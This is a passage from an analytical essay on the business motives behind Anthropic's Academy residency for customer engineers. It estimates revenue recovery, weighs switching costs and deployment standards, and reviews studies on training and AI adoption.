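Training can also reveal who is good. David Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, found that American temp agencies used free computer courses to attract abler workers and identify them before other employers did. The residency similarly lets Anthropic assess the best engineers of its customers and partners. Anthropic could then recruit them, but there is no sign that it has, and a consultancy that lost its badge-holders to Anthropic would probably stop nominating people.

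### From trials to daily use

Finished systems can use far more Claude than trials. The manufacturer's contract agent from the earlier pricing example brings Anthropic $66,000 a year on Opus 5.5, but a trial on 500 old contracts would bring in $660. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so the company has a direct interest in getting them from trials to production.

Kelly reports that Corfield said the investment was meant to increase adoption of Claude products as well as improve customers' skills. A company with this commercial motive would make trainees work on live projects and judge them by whether their systems reach production. Anthropic does require a named project, and its stated goal for residents is a system in production, though the badge may not depend on it.

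Growth in Anthropic's existing accounts also supports this explanation. Lorica attributes the company's net revenue retention of about 900% to customers who started small and then expanded. Sacra explains that accounts can expand without adding users because agents make more model calls as customers give them longer and more complicated tasks.

Much of Claude's success so far has been with programmers, who can install Claude Code and use it the same day with little help. But an insurer that wants Claude to process claims has to connect it to old systems and persuade several departments that it is safe. The residency seems designed for this harder kind of sale.

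But Anthropic can earn only a limited amount from it. Lorica observes that companies may write more software when it becomes cheaper to write, while faster claims processing may just leave less work to do. An insurer that receives 200,000 claims a year will not start receiving 400,000 just because Claude handles them cheaply. Once the insurer's claims agent is finished, Anthropic's revenue from that insurer grows only if the insurer finds another job for Claude.

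Good engineers also waste fewer tokens. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats an AI consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A competent engineer would have set a spending limit. Anthropic would have earned much less that month, but a finance chief who receives such a bill is unlikely to approve the next project.

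Accenture and Capgemini fit this explanation best, since their engineers can put one system after another into production. Deloitte fits for a different reason, since many of the 470,000 people it has given access to Claude may hardly use it. McKinsey fits less well if its residents return to advisory work, which uses few tokens. The wish for more usage explains the programme's design better than the shortage does, because a company worried only about the shortage could have run a longer course with no project.

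### Recovering $10,000

The calculation below estimates how much extra Claude revenue would repay the cost of training one engineer. It uses the Academy's published budget of roughly $10,000 per engineer and leaves out what the employer pays. It assumes that each resident builds something like the contract agent, which uses $66,000 of Claude a year, and counts only revenue from projects that would have failed without the training.

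The answer depends on Anthropic's profit margin, which can be measured in several ways. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.28 billion, a margin of 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. It is too high for this purpose because it leaves out the cloud providers' share of sales, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost, as Futurum Group explains. If the providers take 16 cents of each dollar of sales they handle, as in 2025, and handle 48% of sales, the margin falls to about 78%.

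Sacra's third-quarter figures give a margin of 42% after all computing costs, including the cost of developing new models. At the low end, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the adjusted operating margin for the first half of the year at 10%, which accounts for wages and most other expenses but not payment in shares.

| Assumed margin | Costs included | Extra Claude revenue needed | Projects out of 100 that the training must rescue, if each system runs for a year |
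|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Serving customers | $11,800 | 18 |
| 78% | Serving customers and cloud providers' share | $12,800 | 19 |
| 42% | All computing, including research | $23,800 | 36 |
| 10% | Most operating costs | $100,000 | More than 100 |

The 78% row fits best here. Anthropic will spend the same on research whether or not one manufacturer's contract agent goes live, so the agent does not have to cover a share of that spending. At 78%, the training pays for itself if it rescues about one project in five, or one in ten if the systems run for two years.

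Changing the outcome of one project in five is harder than it sounds. Anthropic selects strong engineers, and their employers choose the projects, so perhaps 70 in 100 projects would succeed without any training. The training would then have to make 19 of the other 30 succeed. Over two years it would need to do this for about ten, which is more believable. The target is also easier to reach with larger systems, or if the training improves the engineer's later projects, which the table leaves out.

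The $100 million is small relative to Anthropic's revenue. At a 78% margin, Anthropic would recover all of it from about $128 million of extra revenue, or roughly 17 hours' worth at the third quarter's pace. Even at a 10% margin, it would need less than a week's worth. Any one of the motives would have been enough to justify spending this amount, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered most to Anthropic.

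### Whether the training ties customers to Claude

Investors want Anthropic's customers to have high switching costs, meaning they would lose a lot of money, time or skills by moving to another supplier. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, an analyst note, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months and argues that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, which companies have built into the systems that test and release their software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says Anthropic has to become so deeply integrated into its clients' operations that switching would be almost impossible.

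If the Academy existed for this purpose, it would concentrate on tools that work only with Claude, as some of its teaching surely does. The next table estimates, from the stages Anthropic has described, how much of the residency would be useful to an engineer who later built with another company's model.

| What a resident practises | How much carries over to another model |
|---|---|
| Choosing a task worth automating | All of it |
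| Getting access to data and passing a security review | Nearly all, though a new supplier needs its own checks |
| Collecting test cases with known answers | All the cases, but the engineer has to run them again |
| Writing an agent's instructions | Most of the text, after more testing |
| Building with Anthropic's own agent tools | The design, but much less of the code |
| Knowing where Claude fails and what it costs | Very little |

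Anthropic has made some of this work easier to move to other platforms. Its Agent Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can reuse for a particular kind of task, such as checking a supplier contract. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and says more than 70 platforms, including ChatGPT, have since adopted it. This does not prove that Anthropic is indifferent to switching costs, since a customer may be more willing to start with Claude if leaving looks easy, and then never get around to leaving.

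There is also direct evidence that customers switch models. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential". Lorica adds that models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That figure reflects customers moving from one Claude model to a newer one, so it is weak evidence of their loyalty to Anthropic, but it does suggest that changing the model inside a system is often quite easy.

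The skills that carry over may be the most valuable to employers. In *Human Capital Investments and Employee Performance*, Ravi Bapna and colleagues (2013) studied employees of an Indian IT services company and linked each extra unit of training to a 2.14% improvement in performance. General training helped, but they found no such benefit from training useful only at that company. The comparison is loose because knowledge of Claude is more widely useful than knowledge of one company's internal procedures. Still, the finding gives employers some reason to care more about the top half of the table than the bottom half.

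An employer loses out when a trained engineer leaves, whereas Anthropic loses out when the engineer starts building on a rival's model. Suppose 20 of 100 badge-holders change jobs in a year, and 15 of them go to companies that use Claude. Their old employers have lost 20 trained people, while Anthropic has lost the benefit of only five. An employer can protect itself by giving the engineer interesting work and a raise, or by making sure somebody else understands the system.

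Anthropic has less protection against engineers who stay with their employers and use GPT or Gemini. If half of an engineer's later projects go to rivals, the training earns Anthropic half as much. Anthropic can accept that because it has only $10,000 to recover. It may also have no choice, since companies like Capgemini would be unlikely to send their best engineers to a course that stopped them from working with other suppliers.

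The training probably makes it a little harder for customers to switch from Claude. An engineer who knows one set of tools well will be slower with another for a few weeks, and will tend to recommend the familiar one. But most of the work of switching comes from the finished system, which somebody would have to adapt and test again whether or not a badge-holder built it. If Anthropic mainly wanted lock-in, it could get more from the discounts it already offers customers who sign long contracts.

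### A standard for deployments

Corfield gives another reason for the programme in his interview with Millward. He wants Anthropic to set "a common set of standards" for customers and partners, and twice refers to a "duty of care", once when discussing how to make sure the technology "lands properly". Anthropic has a commercial interest in such standards because, when a bank's agent sends money to the wrong account, the headlines may name Claude even if the fault lay in the permissions that the bank's own engineer gave it.

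A company trying to prevent such failures would set hard exams and accept that many people will fail them. Corfield promises hard exams, but they make his target of 10,000 engineers harder to reach. If Anthropic falls behind in the middle of next year, it will have to choose between keeping the exams hard and meeting the target, and a published pass rate would let outsiders see which it chose.

Outside evaluation would also help. Anthropic's *Program overview* says that another organisation, Social Finance, is responsible for measurement and evaluation of Claude Corps, the fellowship that places people in non-profits. Anthropic has not named an outside evaluator for the Academy.

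This explanation fits the two banks well, because a failure at a regulated company would be public and expensive. It fits Deloitte only partly, because the residency would not have included the staff who produced its Australian report.

There is some evidence from SAP, the German software company, that a supplier's certification can be valuable. SAP certifies other firms' programs that work properly with its own. In *Cocreation of Value in a Platform Ecosystem*, Marco Ceccagnoli and colleagues (2012) followed 1,210 small software companies from 1996 to 2004. Companies that became SAP partners had higher sales afterwards and were more likely to go public. The benefit was greater for companies with stronger intellectual property or better marketing and sales capabilities.

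SAP was certifying products, though, not people as the Academy does. Better companies may also have been more likely to apply, although the researchers tried to allow for that. And the study measured the partners' gains, not how much SAP earned. The last finding about the partners is the most useful for the Academy. If badges work in a similar way, Accenture and McKinsey, which already know how to sell, may gain more from them than the small specialist firms that Anthropic also wants to attract.

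### Studies of training and outside help

No available research tests the residency itself, because nobody will earn a badge until early 2027. Several studies examine related questions, such as whether companies do better with outside help and whether training makes AI more useful.

*The GenAI Divide*, a widely quoted report from an MIT project by Aditya Challapally and colleagues (2025), compared AI projects that companies carried out with external partners with those they built alone. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. About two thirds of the partnered projects reached deployment, compared with about one third of those built alone. Consultancies have every reason to quote this large difference, but the companies chose for themselves whether to hire a partner. Those with bigger budgets and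 clearer plans are more likely to hire one and also more likely to succeed, so the partners may not explain the whole difference. The finding also counts slightly against the approach of the Academy's banks, which are building with their own staff, although Anthropic's support means they don't fit fully into either group.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) had much better data but studied a simpler use of AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. When employers encouraged the use of chatbots, the share of workers who used them rose from 47% to 83%. Training was also common. Yet users saved only about 3% of their time on average, and the researchers could rule out effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%. Those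 chatbots were far weaker than today's agents, so the small savings are out of date, but the gap between use and results may remain, because an employer can get most workers to use a chatbot without changing how the work gets done.

Bad training can do harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 BCG consultants on business problems, including one designed so that GPT-4 would tend to mislead its users. About 84% of the consultants who worked on that problem without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to using it. The introduction may have made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its errors. Four days of practice and a 12-week project should do more than a short introduction, but the result is a good reason to test residents on problems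 that Claude gets wrong.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Hyunjin Kim, Rembrand Koning and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 515 startups. The researchers showed some of the startups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The researchers chose the groups at random, so other explanations are much less plausible than they are for the difference reported in *The GenAI Divide*. A bank such as Morgan Stanley cannot reorganise itself in a week, as a startup can, so it is unlikely to double its revenue.

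The startups benefited from learning where to use AI. The Academy teaches engineers how to choose a use case, but it requires each of them to arrive with a project the employer has already picked. If large companies are as bad at picking projects as the startups apparently were, some residents will spend 12 weeks building a good system for the wrong job. Anthropic could easily reduce that risk by letting residents change projects after the first four days.
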